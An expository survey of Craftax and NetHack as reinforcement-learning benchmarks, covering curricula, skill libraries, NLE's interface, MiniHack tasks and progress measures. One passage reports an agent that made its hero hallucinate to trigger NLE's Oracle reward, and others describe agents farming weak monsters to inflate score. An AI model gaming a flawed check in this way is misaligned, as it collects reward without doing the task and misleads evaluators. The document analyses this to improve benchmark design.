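Automatic curricula, which choose the worlds an agent trains on, helped a little. Prioritised level replay (PLR) stores the worlds where it estimates that the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and trains the agent on them again. It was the only curriculum that did clearly better than training on random worlds. Another, ACCEL, also edits the stored worlds. With one kind of editing, agents collected diamonds in more than 30% of episodes on the edited worlds but in only 7% on ordinary ones, probably because the edits had made the worlds easier. Curricula also had less room to improve on random worlds than in earlier tests on mazes. Some of those mazes had no solution, while every Craftax world is playable, and the Craftax test worlds came from the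 same generator as the random training worlds.

Training the PPO agent with memory for 10 billion steps instead of 1 billion also barely improved its performance, and it still did not reach the gnomish mines. In both runs, the return started rising faster near the end, from about the same level. The designers attribute this to the training schedule, which makes the network's updates smaller over time, so the rise does not show that the agent would have kept improving.

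Progress at 1 million steps has been slow. As of May 2026, Wizwand's *Reinforcement Learning on Craftax 1M environment interactions*, a page that collects published results, lists Kim and colleagues' method first, at 7.09% of the maximum return. This is about 16 points, almost the same as their agent earned in Craftax-Classic, where it reached 72.5% of the maximum of 22. With only 1 million steps, agents still learn little beyond the Crafter part of the game.

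### Reaching level 6

In September 2026, Cornelisse reported an agent with a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum. It makes armour, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to the fire realm on level 6. It trained from scratch with PPO for 20 billion steps, and its policy is a 14-million-parameter network with an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next. The best agent at Craftax's launch also combined PPO with a recurrent memory.

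In the reward table, the three easier groups of achievements add up to 154 points, so Cornelisse's agent, with 162, must have unlocked at least one very advanced achievement. The six achievements of the ice realm and the graveyard are worth 48 points, so an agent that never gets below level 6 can earn at most 178. Cornelisse's agent therefore collects about nine tenths of the points available on the floors it reaches, and three quarters of the points it lacks are on the last two floors. The fire realm's resistance to fire is a likely obstacle, because it makes the agent's fireballs useless there.

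Cornelisse attributes Craftax's difficulty to credit assignment over very long episodes and to the need to balance progress against survival. For example, gathering materials for armour exposes the agent to monsters on the surface but protects it later in the dungeon.

Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps to find out how much an agent can discover by luck. It placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%, but it never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. PPO can only reinforce actions that the agent has already tried, so each achievement it learns has to make others easier to reach by chance, as collecting wood does for tables and tools. Learning stalls when none of the agent's reliable skills bring it close to the next reward.

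### Skills written by language models

Some systems from 2026 use a language model to supply these intermediate steps. In *SCALAR* (2026), the model proposes skills, each with starting conditions and an expected result, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each one. The system then uses successful attempts to correct the model's proposals. In tests on Craftax and Craftax-Classic, it collected diamonds in 88% of episodes, compared with 47% for the best alternative. It also entered the gnomish mines in 9% of episodes, while earlier methods never reached them. It needs a fixed vocabulary for describing the game, and its training method saves and restores game states, which many environments do not allow.

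In *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026), the language model also chooses the goals. It reads the game's source code and writes each skill as a short program with a test for success and a list of requirements. The program for a stone pickaxe, for example, requires wood, stone and a nearby table. If the player has no stone, the program passes control to the skill for mining stone, which may in turn require a wooden pickaxe. The program repeats this check at every step, and the agent is rewarded for completing whichever skill is active. A new skill stays in the collection only if training raises the agent's success rate on it by at least five percentage points. A network trained with PPO, rather than the language model, chooses the agent's actions.

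After 100 million steps on Craftax-Classic, the agent made iron tools in over 94% of episodes and collected diamonds in 16%. The researchers had removed all mention of the official achievements from the code the model read. When they replaced the step-by-step check with fixed sequences of tasks, the average success rate over the 22 achievements fell from 67.2% to 44.2%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adapting to the current situation.

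On full Craftax, the system trained for 2 billion steps, produced about 90 skills and got as far as the sewers on level 3. In the dark mines, one skill moves the player to the edge of the lit area and another places a torch there, so the agent explores the floor by repeating them. In four test tasks, a language model wrote plans that combined the skills, and the agent scored 50.5 out of 100. An agent trained on Craftax's own rewards and then on each task scored 47.9, and a language model that chose every action itself scored 6.7. Bornemann and colleagues kept the player's health above a minimum in these tests, so the player could not die. Their scores are not comparable with Cornelisse's return, because the player could die in that experiment.

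In the Minecraft win by Faldor and colleagues, the agents' 2,783 programs controlled the characters directly through Mineflayer, a library that Bornemann and colleagues put at 13,000 lines of code. In *CODE-SHARP*, by contrast, the trained network had to learn movement and fighting itself.

In these results, PPO without a language model has gone deepest into Craftax. But Cornelisse's agent trained for ten times as many steps as the one in *CODE-SHARP*, and it also received Craftax's own rewards, which steer an agent from easy achievements to hard ones. Goals from a language model are most useful in a game that lacks such rewards.

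### Better learning or more computing

Cornelisse's 20 billion steps are 20,000 times the limit that Hafner set for Crafter so that computing power would not affect the comparison. At five steps per second, they would take about 127 years to play. The designer who finished Craftax in five hours would have taken about 90,000 steps at that pace. The agent learns extremely slowly by this standard, although the designer already knew all the rules.

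Cornelisse's agent trained for twice as many steps as the launch agent with memory, but that alone is unlikely to explain why it reached level 6 when the launch agent could not reach level 2. On Craftax-Classic, ten times as many steps made Naderi and colleagues' agent only somewhat better at finding diamonds. The network or the training settings probably mattered too. Running Cornelisse's method for 1 billion steps would help separate these effects, and the result would also count under Craftax's official rules.

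A step limit also doesn't fully keep computing power out of a comparison. Within 1 million steps, a researcher can still use a lot of computing power on a large world model and on training with play that the model predicts. Running 20 billion steps, meanwhile, no longer requires a large budget. It would take about 21 hours on one GPU at the speed reported in *Craftax*, and less than two hours at the fastest CUDA speed, though a network of 14 million parameters would probably run more slowly. The Craftax designers chose the larger step budget to study open-ended learning, which by definition should not stop after a fixed amount of experience.

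The two budgets therefore measure different abilities. Cornelisse's result is progress in what a simple algorithm can learn when practice is plentiful, but it doesn't show that agents need less practice. The 7% result at 1 million steps suggests that they still need a great deal. *Training artificial electric fish in under a minute* (Cornelisse, 2026) gives three conditions for the first approach: a clearly specified objective, a sufficiently accurate simulator and plenty of samples. Craftax meets all three, but the smaller budget is the more relevant test for a robot that has to learn in the physical world, where every step takes time and may cause damage.

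## NetHack as a learning environment

Craftax imitates NetHack on a much smaller scale. One of Craftax's designers took about five hours to beat the game. People often take years to win NetHack for the first time, even with a wiki, as Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues note in *MiniHack the Planet* (2021).

### The rules of NetHack

The player controls a hero who starts at the top of a dungeon with more than 50 generated levels and must fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, then carry it back to the top. This opens five final levels, the four Elemental Planes and the Astral Plane. The player wins, or "ascends", by offering the Amulet to the hero's god on the Astral Plane. Death is permanent, so after a hero dies, the next game starts with a new hero on level 1 of a new dungeon.

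The levels form a rough line with side branches. The first branch, the Gnomish Mines, starts somewhere on levels 2 to 4. The Oracle, a character who appears in every game, is somewhere on levels 5 to 9. One level below her, a staircase leads up into another branch, Sokoban. The player sees only the parts of a level that the hero has discovered, and monsters move out of sight. Some doors and passages stay hidden until the hero searches for them. Simulated dice decide the results of attacks and many other events. Players die of avoidable mistakes so often that they have an acronym for it, YASD ("yet another stupid death").

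Before the game starts, the player picks a race, a gender, a moral alignment and one of 13 roles, such as monk, wizard or tourist, or lets the game pick them at random. These choices affect the hero's abilities and starting items, and some monsters are friendly to certain races. A strategy that works well for one hero can therefore work badly for another.

Küttler and colleagues say an expert's winning game of NetHack takes tens of thousands of turns and an average one takes hundreds of thousands, or several days of play. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* gives a lower range of 10,000 to 100,000 turns.

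### Crossing the water to Medusa

Küttler and colleagues use the Medusa level, far down in the dungeon, to show how NetHack's items, monsters and hazards affect one another. The hero has to get past Medusa, who lives on an island. The surrounding water rusts metal weapons and armour and erases scrolls and spellbooks. It may also contain a kraken, which can seize and drown the hero.

Grease from a can protects metal from rust, keeps the contents of a greased bag dry, and stops a kraken from gripping greased armour. But if the can is cursed, the grease gets on the hero's hands, and they drop their weapon and rings. The hero can wipe the grease off with a towel. A hero with the right magic can avoid the water altogether by freezing it and walking across, and snow boots help them keep their footing on the ice.

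Medusa's gaze turns the hero to stone. The hero can cover their eyes with a towel and fight her blind, or hold up a mirror so that she turns herself to stone. The towel also has other uses in the game, such as serving as a weapon when wet.

A player may have picked up the towel or the grease thousands of turns before reaching Medusa, and has to realise that it is useful here. People can look this up, but an agent that learns only from reward would have to reach Medusa many times with various items to discover what works, and most of its mistakes would end the game.

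### Observations and actions

At each step, NLE can give the agent the following information.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Map | A grid of 21 by 79 cells, with a number in each cell that identifies the monster, item or part of the dungeon shown there |
| Status | 25 numbers, including the hero's position, health, strength, hunger, gold, dungeon level and score |
| Message | Up to 256 characters of text from the top of the screen |
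| Inventory | Up to 55 items, each with its type, a short description and the letter that selects it |

A player sees the map as coloured letters and punctuation marks, some of which stand for different monsters depending on their colour. NLE avoids this ambiguity by using almost 6,000 different numbers, each with one meaning. It can also supply the whole screen as 24 rows of 80 characters.

The messages contain much information that the map does not show. In an example from Küttler and colleagues, a hero places a figurine on the ground and it turns into an Archon, a powerful monster that blinds and then kills the hero. In the next messages, the hero's medallion feels warm, the hero feels much better and the medallion crumbles to dust. This means that the medallion has saved the hero's life and can't do so again.

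The agent has 93 actions. Sixteen of them move the hero, either a single step or at a run, in one of eight directions. The other 77 are commands such as eat, open, kick, read and pray. Each action corresponds to a key on a human player's keyboard, and many commands take several keys. To put on a ring, the agent chooses the command, then the letter of the ring, then a hand. The meaning of a key also depends on the situation. For example, S normally saves the game, but it can also select an item with that letter.

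NLE was built on NetHack 3.6.6, the newest version in 2020. According to PyPI's *NetHack Learning Environment (NLE)* page, the current release, from April 2026, uses version 3.6.7. The volunteer NetHack DevTeam (2026) released NetHack 5.0.0 on 2 May 2026. Keeping to an old version makes results easier to compare, but recordings of people playing 5.0.0 will not fully match the game in NLE.

### Seven starter tasks

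The learning agents of 2020 could not win NetHack, so Küttler and colleagues supplied seven smaller tasks, each with a goal easier to reach than retrieving the Amulet of Yendor.

| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Staircase | 100 for reaching the stairs down to the next level within 1,000 steps |
| Pet | 100 for reaching the stairs with the hero's pet alongside |
| Eat | The increase in the hero's nutrition |
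| Gold | The amount of gold collected |
| Scout | 1 for each map cell seen for the first time |
| Score | The increase in the game's own score |
| Oracle | 1,000 for reaching the Oracle |

Even the staircase task is fairly hard, because the route may lead through a locked door or a hidden passage. In the pet task, the hero's kitten or dog may die or fall through a trap door, which makes success impossible. In all seven tasks, the agent loses 0.001 for any action that does not advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall or moving through a menu.

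An agent can also earn a simple reward without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent by Martin Klissarov and colleagues that learned from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in NetHack. In the Oracle task, the agent learned to make its hero hallucinate, which changes how monsters appear on the map. NLE checked only for an Oracle symbol next to the hero, so it gave the reward even when the hero was hallucinating that symbol. Earlier agents had not found this trick.

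### The agents of 2020

Küttler and colleagues trained their first agents with IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game running in parallel. They trained separate agents for a monk, a valkyrie, a wizard and a tourist, with five runs of 1 billion steps for each hero and task. Every episode used a new dungeon. The agents received the map, a close-up of the nine-by-nine area around the hero, and the status numbers, but not the messages or the inventory. They could only move, search, kick and eat. The rows marked "with bonus" show agents that also trained with RND, the novelty reward that Hafner tested on Crafter.

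| Result | Monk | Valkyrie | Wizard | Tourist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase, success rate (%) | 77 | 75 | 80 | 50 |
| Staircase, with bonus (%) | 91 | 91 | 67 | 57 |
| Pet, success rate (%) | 62 | 63 | 67 | 26 |
| Pet, with bonus (%) | 74 | 82 | 70 | 49 |
| Score task, mean score | 748 | 573 | 314 | 11 |
| Score task, mean score with bonus | 780 | 647 | 352 | 219 |
| Score task, mean dungeon level | 5.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

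The same method earned a mean score of 748 with a monk and 11 with a tourist, so a NetHack score means little unless the researchers also name the hero. The highest score in the last thousand monk games without the bonus was 4,408, in a game that ended when a warg, a kind of large wolf, killed the hero on level 9. Scores for people who win the game start in the low hundreds of thousands.

The agents did learn some useful behaviour. They kicked in locked doors, although a hero who kicks a wall by mistake loses health and can die. One of the wizard's five best games ended that way. They also learned to search for hidden doors, which can take many attempts in many places. Küttler and colleagues suggest that easy dungeons helped the agents with harder ones. When the stairs are nearby, the agent gets a reward early and can build on what it has learned.

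In the eating task, the valkyrie survived longest, averaging 1,713 steps. The monk and the tourist start with food, so they can earn quick rewards by eating all of it at once, at the risk of choking. The valkyrie has to hunt for food, which works better in the long run.

Only one agent, a valkyrie, ever completed the Oracle task, and it did so in a single lucky episode, for a reported success rate of 0.02%, or one episode in 5,000. Küttler and colleagues reported that 863,918,816 simulated heroes died over the whole project.

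### MiniHack

When an agent dies on level 5, its score does not show whether it explored badly, planned badly, forgot something or ran out of food. In 2021, Samvelyan and colleagues released MiniHack, a tool for using parts of NetHack to build small tests of particular abilities.

MiniHack uses the same language that NetHack's developers use to describe the game's levels. In a few lines, a researcher can specify a room, a river of lava and a sleeping monster, and randomize any of the details so that every episode is different. By default, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a staircase, but researchers can reward other events, such as eating an apple.

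The first release included 44 navigation tasks, in which the agent mostly moves around, and 24 skill tasks, in which it uses items and has 75 actions. The table lists some of these tasks and the abilities that Samvelyan and colleagues assigned to each.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Memento | See a monster at the start, walk down a corridor, then take the turning that this type of monster indicates | Memory |
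| River | Push boulders into a river to make a crossing | Planning |
| CorridorBattle | Lure a pack of rats into a corridor and fight them one at a time | Planning and memory |
| KeyRoom | Find a key and unlock the room that contains the stairs | Exploration |
| LavaCross | Pick up an item that lets the hero float over lava or freeze it, and use it | Picking up and selecting items |
| Wand of Death | Kill a monster with a wand | Selecting an item and aiming it |

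Researchers can make these tasks harder one step at a time to find where an agent starts to fail. In the easiest version of Wand of Death, the hero already has the wand and only needs to use it on a sleeping monster. In the next version, the hero has to pick up the wand, walk to the monster, kill it and continue to the stairs. In the hardest, the wand lies somewhere in a maze, and a minotaur guards the centre.

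Samvelyan and colleagues' agents learned the easiest version but made no progress on the second. They also solved KeyRoom in a 5-by-5-cell room, but none solved it at 15 by 15. They never earned any reward in the hardest version of River, which adds monsters and lava. NetHack's length is therefore not the only source of its difficulty, since agents also failed on small tasks that combined a few steps.

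However, MiniHack's navigation and skill tasks turn off the game's menus by default. The navigation tasks also turn off prompts, which are questions such as which item to use, but the skill tasks keep them.

### What the agents could not see

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (Matthews, D'Oro et al., 2026), a post in the ICLR blog track, argues that the usual ways of connecting agents to NLE make many basic actions difficult or impossible. Agents often can't see open menus, relate prompts to the items they carry, or tell which role they are playing. Matthews and colleagues proposed a fix for each problem and tested several of the fixes on small MiniHack tasks.

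**Menus.** NetHack opens a menu when the hero casts a spell, takes something out of a container or picks up items from a pile. The original NLE agent's input did not include menus. Some later agents receive only the part of the screen around the hero, so a menu is visible only when the hero is near the top right corner. Others receive the whole screen, but their networks process the words of a menu the same way as the walls and monsters on the map. An agent that fails to detect an open menu may try to walk or fight, and its key presses go to the menu instead.

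The proposed software finds the menu on the screen and passes the words of each entry to the agent. It also adds actions such as "menu option 1" and "menu option 2", and converts them into the right letters. In the test, two gems lie in a pile in random order, and the agent earns a reward for picking up only the one named "pick me up". The agent learned to do this with the new menu system.

This fix needs a way to represent text. Matthews and colleagues took the 3,000 most common words from the messages in recorded human games, and the agent learned their meanings during training. The agent receives the words of a menu entry without their order, which is simpler and faster to process than full sentences. Standard language-model vocabularies slowed training too much, and they suit ordinary text better than NetHack's, where "gnome" and "wand" are among the 50 most common words.

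When the player chooses to throw something, NetHack prompts for an item and lists letters such as a, b and h. The agent has to match these letters to its inventory, which is possible in principle but very hard to learn from reward. The new software looks up the letters and shows the agent the items themselves, and the agent picks one using the same numbered options as in a menu. The agent also learned to do this in a test where the hero carries several gems and has to drop only the one named "put me down".

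Most earlier work on NLE did not use the full set of actions, according to *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*. This can cause a further problem, since an agent without the S key, for example, cannot select the item assigned that letter.

NLE has always provided descriptions of every item the hero carries, but many agents do not use them. Matthews and colleagues add these descriptions to what the agent sees at every step. In their test, the hero starts with a ring that protects against either fire or cold, and can choose to fight fire monsters or ice monsters. The agent learned to read its inventory and choose accordingly.

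Most agents have to infer their role and race from their abilities and items. The new software opens the game's page of character attributes at the start of each episode and keeps the information available throughout. Matthews and colleagues do not describe a separate test of this change.

They then combined all the changes and trained a PPO agent on the full game, using the scout reward instead of the score. The agent explored more of the dungeon than one without the changes, but they described the improvement as modest.

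These problems came only partly from the interface. NLE already supplied the inventory and could supply the whole screen, including any open menu, but researchers had often built agents that ignored this information or could hardly use it.

### Whether NetHack measures reasoning

Researchers often present NetHack as a test of reasoning over long periods. Winning surely requires something like this, as the crossing to Medusa shows. But an agent can also do badly because it lacks the necessary information or actions. If its observations leave out its inventory, they don't show that it has a can of grease. If it can only move, search, kick and eat, it couldn't use the grease anyway. The failures of such agents are therefore weak evidence about their ability to plan.

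The same doubt applies to some of the MiniHack results. In the skill tasks, the agents saw the map, status numbers and messages, but not a description of the inventory. Samvelyan and colleagues attributed the agents' failure on the second Wand of Death task to a lack of exploration. That may be right, but the agents also had to learn which letter selected the wand without seeing the list of items. Repeating the experiment with the 2026 fixes would show how much the missing inventory mattered.

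Early progress in NetHack is not good evidence of reasoning either. The 2020 agent that played as a monk reached level 5 on average without seeing the game's messages or its own inventory, and with only a handful of actions available.

However, the modest gain on the full game limits the critique, because removing hidden menus should have helped much more if they had been the main obstacle. One possible reason for the small gain is that PPO agents die too early for most items to matter. Another is that an agent that can see an item still has to discover its use by trial and error. The reward in the gem tests comes soon after the right choice, whereas the benefit of picking up a can of grease in the full game may come thousands of turns later, if at all.

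*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, a follow-up paper, used the improved setup with the full set of actions. In its system, a controller repeatedly sets the weights of five rewards, such as those for eating food or improving the hero's armour, and a second policy acts on these weights. Plain PPO entered the Gnomish Mines in fewer than half of its games and rarely reached the Oracle, probably because it kept going down and never turned back. The new system often reached both places.

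Matthews and colleagues concluded that the system did better because it explored more widely. They tested whether better long-term planning explained the improvement by changing how much the controller valued distant rewards, which made little difference to the results. An agent can therefore make real progress in NetHack without getting better at long-term reasoning.

The critique applies much less to language models. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), for example, the model receives its observations as text, and its actions include replies to prompts and the letters that select menu entries. Hidden menus are therefore unlikely to explain a poor result in this kind of setup. The same game can be a different test for different agents. In 2020, Küttler and colleagues asked researchers to report the hero, the game options and the allowed actions with every result, but did not ask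 them to report which observations the agent used.

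## How progress and solved status are measured in NetHack

When Küttler and colleagues released NLE, they defined what would count as solving it, but they expected no learning agent to meet that definition in the foreseeable future. Researchers have therefore relied on other measures of progress, and an agent can improve on any of these without getting closer to winning.

### Ten wins in a row

Under the NLE criterion, the environment is solved once agents can be trained to ascend in ten consecutive games without a retry. Each game must use an unseen seed and a random combination of role, race, alignment and gender.

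If an agent wins each game with probability p, its chance of winning ten in a row is p¹⁰. The last column below shows how many games it would need on average to reach its first streak of ten if it could play indefinitely.

| Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning ten in a row | Average games until a first streak of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2,046 |
| 80% | 11% | 42 |
| 90% | 35% | 19 |
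| 93.3% | 50% | 15 |
| 99% | 90% | 11 |

An agent therefore needs a win rate of about 93% for an even chance of passing, and one that wins four games out of five will usually fail. The ban on retries matters because that agent would produce a streak of ten within about 42 games if researchers could select the streak afterwards. Passing once doesn't prove a win rate above 90%, since an agent that wins 74% of its games still passes about one time in twenty.

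Random characters make the test harder, because one weak role can end a streak. Suppose an agent wins 99% of its games with twelve of the 13 roles but only 20% with the other, and each role is equally likely. Its average win rate is 93%, and its chance of passing is slightly less than half, compared with 90% if it won 99% of its games with every role.

Some people can win NetHack consistently. Küttler and colleagues cite a record of 61 wins in a row on a public server as of October 2020. A player who wins 98.9% of games has an even chance of winning any given 61 in a row. The record holder's win rate could be lower, because a record is the best of many attempts and even someone who wins 95% of games would win 61 in a row about 4% of the time. The characters were also not necessarily random, so the record holder may have avoided difficult roles.

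NLE's rules don't restrict training, but they forbid two things during the test. The first is saving the game and reloading it after a mistake. If a game has 100 dangerous moments and the hero has a 95% chance of surviving each one, the hero will survive them all in only about 0.6% of games. A player who saves before each moment and reloads after each death would get through all 100 in about 105 attempts at individual moments.

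Antithesis's search software uses a similar advantage. *What’s the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?* describes how the software scores the game states it finds and continues from a few of the best, such as those with full health and plenty of time left. Even if NLE allowed this, the company's success rate of just under 80% on NetHack seeds would produce ten successes in a row only about 10% of the time.

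The rules also forbid manipulating the random number generator behind the game's simulated dice. Ryan and colleagues describe a bot called SWAGGINZZZ that won a game in 2019 by predicting the rolls and manipulating them in its favour. The bot's creator still thought a bot that wins 99% of games would be extremely complicated to write. Küttler and colleagues considered it very unlikely that any hand-written bot would ever meet their criterion.

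### The game's own score

Until agents win regularly, the NLE criterion can't be used to compare them, because an agent that dies on level 1 and one that dies on level 30 both count as losses. Wins are also too rare to train on, as *AI Finds A Way* points out, since an agent rewarded only for ascending will almost never receive a reward. Researchers therefore need a different measure for comparing agents and a different reward for training them, and the same number may not suit both purposes.

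Küttler and colleagues recommended using NetHack's own score for the time being. Early in the game, most points come from killing monsters and reaching deeper levels. Collecting gold and identifying potions, scrolls and wands also add to the score. Points come often enough for an agent to learn from them, so the score can serve as a training reward.

But an agent can score well without trying to win. New monsters keep appearing on every level, so it can stay near the top of the dungeon and kill weak ones. *AI Finds A Way* reports that many high-scoring agents learned to do this in the NetHack Challenge, a 2021 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* adds that the score has no upper limit, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would never finish the game. This assumes unlimited playing time, but an agent with a time limit can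 also earn points safely by staying where it is.

The score is no better at ranking strong players. Winning scores on the public server ranged from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions, and some experts try to win with as few points as possible. Even among the weak agents of 2020, a higher score often didn't mean a deeper descent. The monk that earned 4,408 points died on level 9, while a valkyrie with 2,176 reached level 12.

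### Counting newly seen cells

The scout measure is the reward from NLE's scout task, which gives one point for each newly seen map cell. An agent earns points by entering a new room, following a passage or going down to a new level, so the measure also works as a training reward. Küttler and colleagues trained separate agents on score and on scout, and the table gives both groups' results without a novelty bonus.

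| Hero | Trained on score: mean score | Trained on score: mean dungeon level | Trained on scout: mean score | Trained on scout: mean dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 748 | 5.4 | 372 | 5.3 |
| Valkyrie | 573 | 4.8 | 331 | 5.1 |
| Wizard | 314 | 3.5 | 222 | 3.8 |
| Tourist | 11 | 1.1 | 105 | 2.7 |

Monks trained on the scout task got about as deep as those trained on the score task, but with half the points. Tourists trained on scout scored higher than those trained to maximise the score, probably because tourists are weak fighters and the scout reward does not depend on killing anything. Küttler and colleagues note that an agent that avoids fights is less likely to die early. It also gains experience levels more slowly, which some human players do on purpose because it keeps the monsters they meet weaker.

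*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* recommends scout as the standard measure of progress because its total is finite. A level has 21 × 79 = 1,659 cells, so 50 levels are worth at most about 83,000 points. The five final levels open only to a hero who carries the Amulet out of the dungeon, so an agent must come close to winning to collect every point. With a bonus for ascending, the best possible policy would win the game.

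This argument assumes a perfect agent, and real agents are far from perfect. A cell on level 2 gives the same reward as a cell on level 40, so an agent can raise its total by fully exploring the easy levels and the Gnomish Mines. It gets no reward for armour, weapons or the items it will need later, and discounting shrinks the bonus for a distant win to almost nothing.

Matthews and colleagues followed this recommendation in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, but also reported how often their agents reached particular places. Like the success rates behind the Crafter score, these figures show what an agent can do as well as how much it earns. An agent that only descends will miss Sokoban, which their new system found about twice as often as the next best agent.

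### Progression from human games

BALROG scores NetHack agents by progression, which runs from 0 to 100. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, a page of the suite's documentation, explains that the in-game score was unsuitable because winning scores vary so much. Paglieri and colleagues instead used a large set of recorded human games to calculate how often players went on to win after reaching each dungeon level. They did the same for each experience level, which measures how powerful the hero has become. An agent's progression is the higher of the two values for the levels it reached. A hero who never gets past dungeon level 1 and experience level 1 has a progression of 0, and a win counts as 100.

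In the best single game of the 2024 tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Its average progress over five games was 0.48%, with a standard error also of 0.48, so the other four games must have counted as zero and that one as about 2.4%. Scores for early progress are this low because most people who get that far still lose.

These probabilities describe people, and an agent at the same point may have a much smaller chance of winning. A person who reaches dungeon level 10 has usually collected useful equipment and learned to fight. An agent that runs for the stairs on every level may arrive with almost nothing and die a few turns later, but it receives the same progression. An agent can also raise its experience level by staying on the early levels and killing monsters, much as it can raise its score. Only the higher of the values for dungeon level and experience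 level counts, so neglecting one of them doesn't reduce an agent's progression.

Progression makes a poor training reward because it changes only when the hero reaches a new dungeon or experience level. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* considers it well founded for judging agents but too sparse to learn from. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* trains its agents on the change in score, then reports their score, progression and deepest dungeon level.

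These three measures can give different impressions of the same games. In that study, 14 language models played NetHack by either choosing every key press or picking from a library of 78 ready-made skills. On average, the skills multiplied the score by 3.8, progression by 2.9 and dungeon level by 2.4. The last ratio understates the change because every hero starts on level 1. The average deepest level rose from 1.19 to 2.88, so the number of levels descended rose almost tenfold, from 0.19 to 1.88.

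### How researchers report results

Küttler and colleagues asked researchers to report the average score over 1,000 games on unseen seeds. They also asked for the allowed actions, the game options, the number of seeds used in training and a full description of the hero, such as "mon-hum-neu-mal" for a neutral human male monk.

Their rules also require researchers to list any action sequences written in advance, such as one that engraves "Elbereth", a word that scares off many monsters. An agent that can do this with a single action never has to learn the keys involved. Prewritten sequences can make a large difference to results. The gains in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* came from functions that people had written for the models, such as "explore" and "emergency escape".

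Recent papers use far fewer than 1,000 games. One of them, *Agent Plasticity* (2026), tests how language-model agents improve with experience. At each checkpoint, all agents play the same set of ten new games. The agents can therefore be compared with one another, but results may improve between checkpoints only because the later dungeons were easier.

| Work | Games behind a NetHack result | Results reported |
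|---|---|---|
| Küttler and colleagues, recommended procedure | 1,000 | Mean score |
| Paglieri and colleagues | 5 | Mean progression |
| *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, GPT-5's landmark rates | 32 | Share of games reaching each level or landmark |
| *Agent Plasticity* | 10 per checkpoint | Mean and median score, mean deepest level |

Cost is one likely reason for the small numbers. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* estimates an average of $4.35 per game when the models chose every key press, so 1,000 games would cost about $4,350 per model. The games in the paper rarely got past the first level, and a full-length game would probably cost much more.

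Small differences in score are unreliable with so few games. In BALROG's text-only results, GPT-4o averaged 0.37%, Llama 3.1 70B 0.35% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.31%. Each model's standard error equals its average, which can happen only if just one of its five games scored above zero, so the ranking of these three models depends on one game each. GPT-5 without the skill library reached level 4 in 3% of games, which is one game out of 32. With the library, it reached that level in 84% of games, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

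The word "seeds" can also mislead, because papers use it for different things. Paglieri and colleagues' five seeds are five games, which show how much results vary between dungeons. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* uses five seeds to mean five separate training runs, which show how much results vary between agents trained in the same way.

NetHack scores are very uneven, so it matters whether a paper reports the mean or the median. If an agent scores 500 in nine games and 50,000 in the tenth, its mean is 5,450 and its median is 500. The mean makes the agent look better than it usually is. But if an agent won 40% of its games and died early in the rest, the median would not reflect the wins. *Agent Plasticity* reports both, which shows an agent's typical score as well as the effect of its best games.

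*PRO-LONG* takes the best result from the first k games in a series and averages it over several series. This suits research on agents that keep notes between games, but the score tends to rise with k even if the agent learns nothing. An agent that wins 10% of its games has a 65% chance of winning at least one game in ten, but only a one in ten billion chance of winning all ten. *PRO-LONG* also limits each game to 20,000 actions, although it says a successful game often takes tens of thousands, so an agent could play well and still run out of actions before winning.

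### What "solved" can mean

People may say that an agent has "solved" or "beaten" NetHack based on very different results. The table lists these results from easiest to hardest and assumes that the agent never reloads a saved game.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One win | A record of one ascension | How often the agent wins |
| Repeated wins with one character | Several wins with the same kind of hero, with all losses reported | Whether the agent can play other heroes |
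| Wins with any character | Wins with every role, with all losses reported | Whether it wins often enough for a streak of ten |
| The NLE criterion | Ten wins in a row on unseen seeds with random characters | How much the agent owes to human knowledge |
| The NLE criterion, by an agent trained from scratch | The same ten wins, by an agent that learned only from play | Whether the method works outside NetHack |

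One win shows that an agent can get through the whole game, which no intermediate measure can show, but it provides very little evidence of reliability. According to Kenny, GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt, with a dwarven valkyrie. One win in three games is compatible with a true win rate of 1% or of 80%. Ryan and colleagues argue that the wins by bots and AI so far depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles.

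Repeated wins with one character are unlikely to be luck, but a strategy that works for a strong fighter may fail with a tourist. Wins with every role would show that the agent can adapt. But an agent that won half its games with each role would still pass the NLE test only about once in a thousand attempts.

The NLE criterion measures reliable play, however the agent achieves it. Training is unrestricted, so an agent may learn from recordings of human games. The rules also do not forbid looking up advice or reading the game's source code during the test. A language model that has read NetHack guides could therefore solve NLE without working out how to get past Medusa on its own. Only the last claim in the table would show that reinforcement learning alone had overcome NetHack's problems of exploration and credit assignment.

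## What procedurally generated worlds test about generalisation

In games that generate a new world for every episode, an agent can't rely on memorised sequences of actions and needs behaviour that works in worlds it has never seen. Researchers measure this with the generalisation gap, the difference between an agent's performance in its training worlds and in new ones.

### The generalisation gap

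The generalisation gap is an agent's average return on its training seeds minus its average return on unseen seeds. If an agent averages 9 points per episode in the worlds it trained on and 6 in new ones, its gap is 3 points. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this measure for "zero-shot" tests, in which the agent gets no further training in the test worlds.

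An agent can have a small gap between training and test performance and still be poor. One that acts at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about 0. The gap is also misleading if the test worlds happen to be easier or harder than the training worlds. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend performance on unseen worlds as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. The gap can help in choosing between two methods, since a method with a small gap is less likely to perform worse than expected outside the training worlds.

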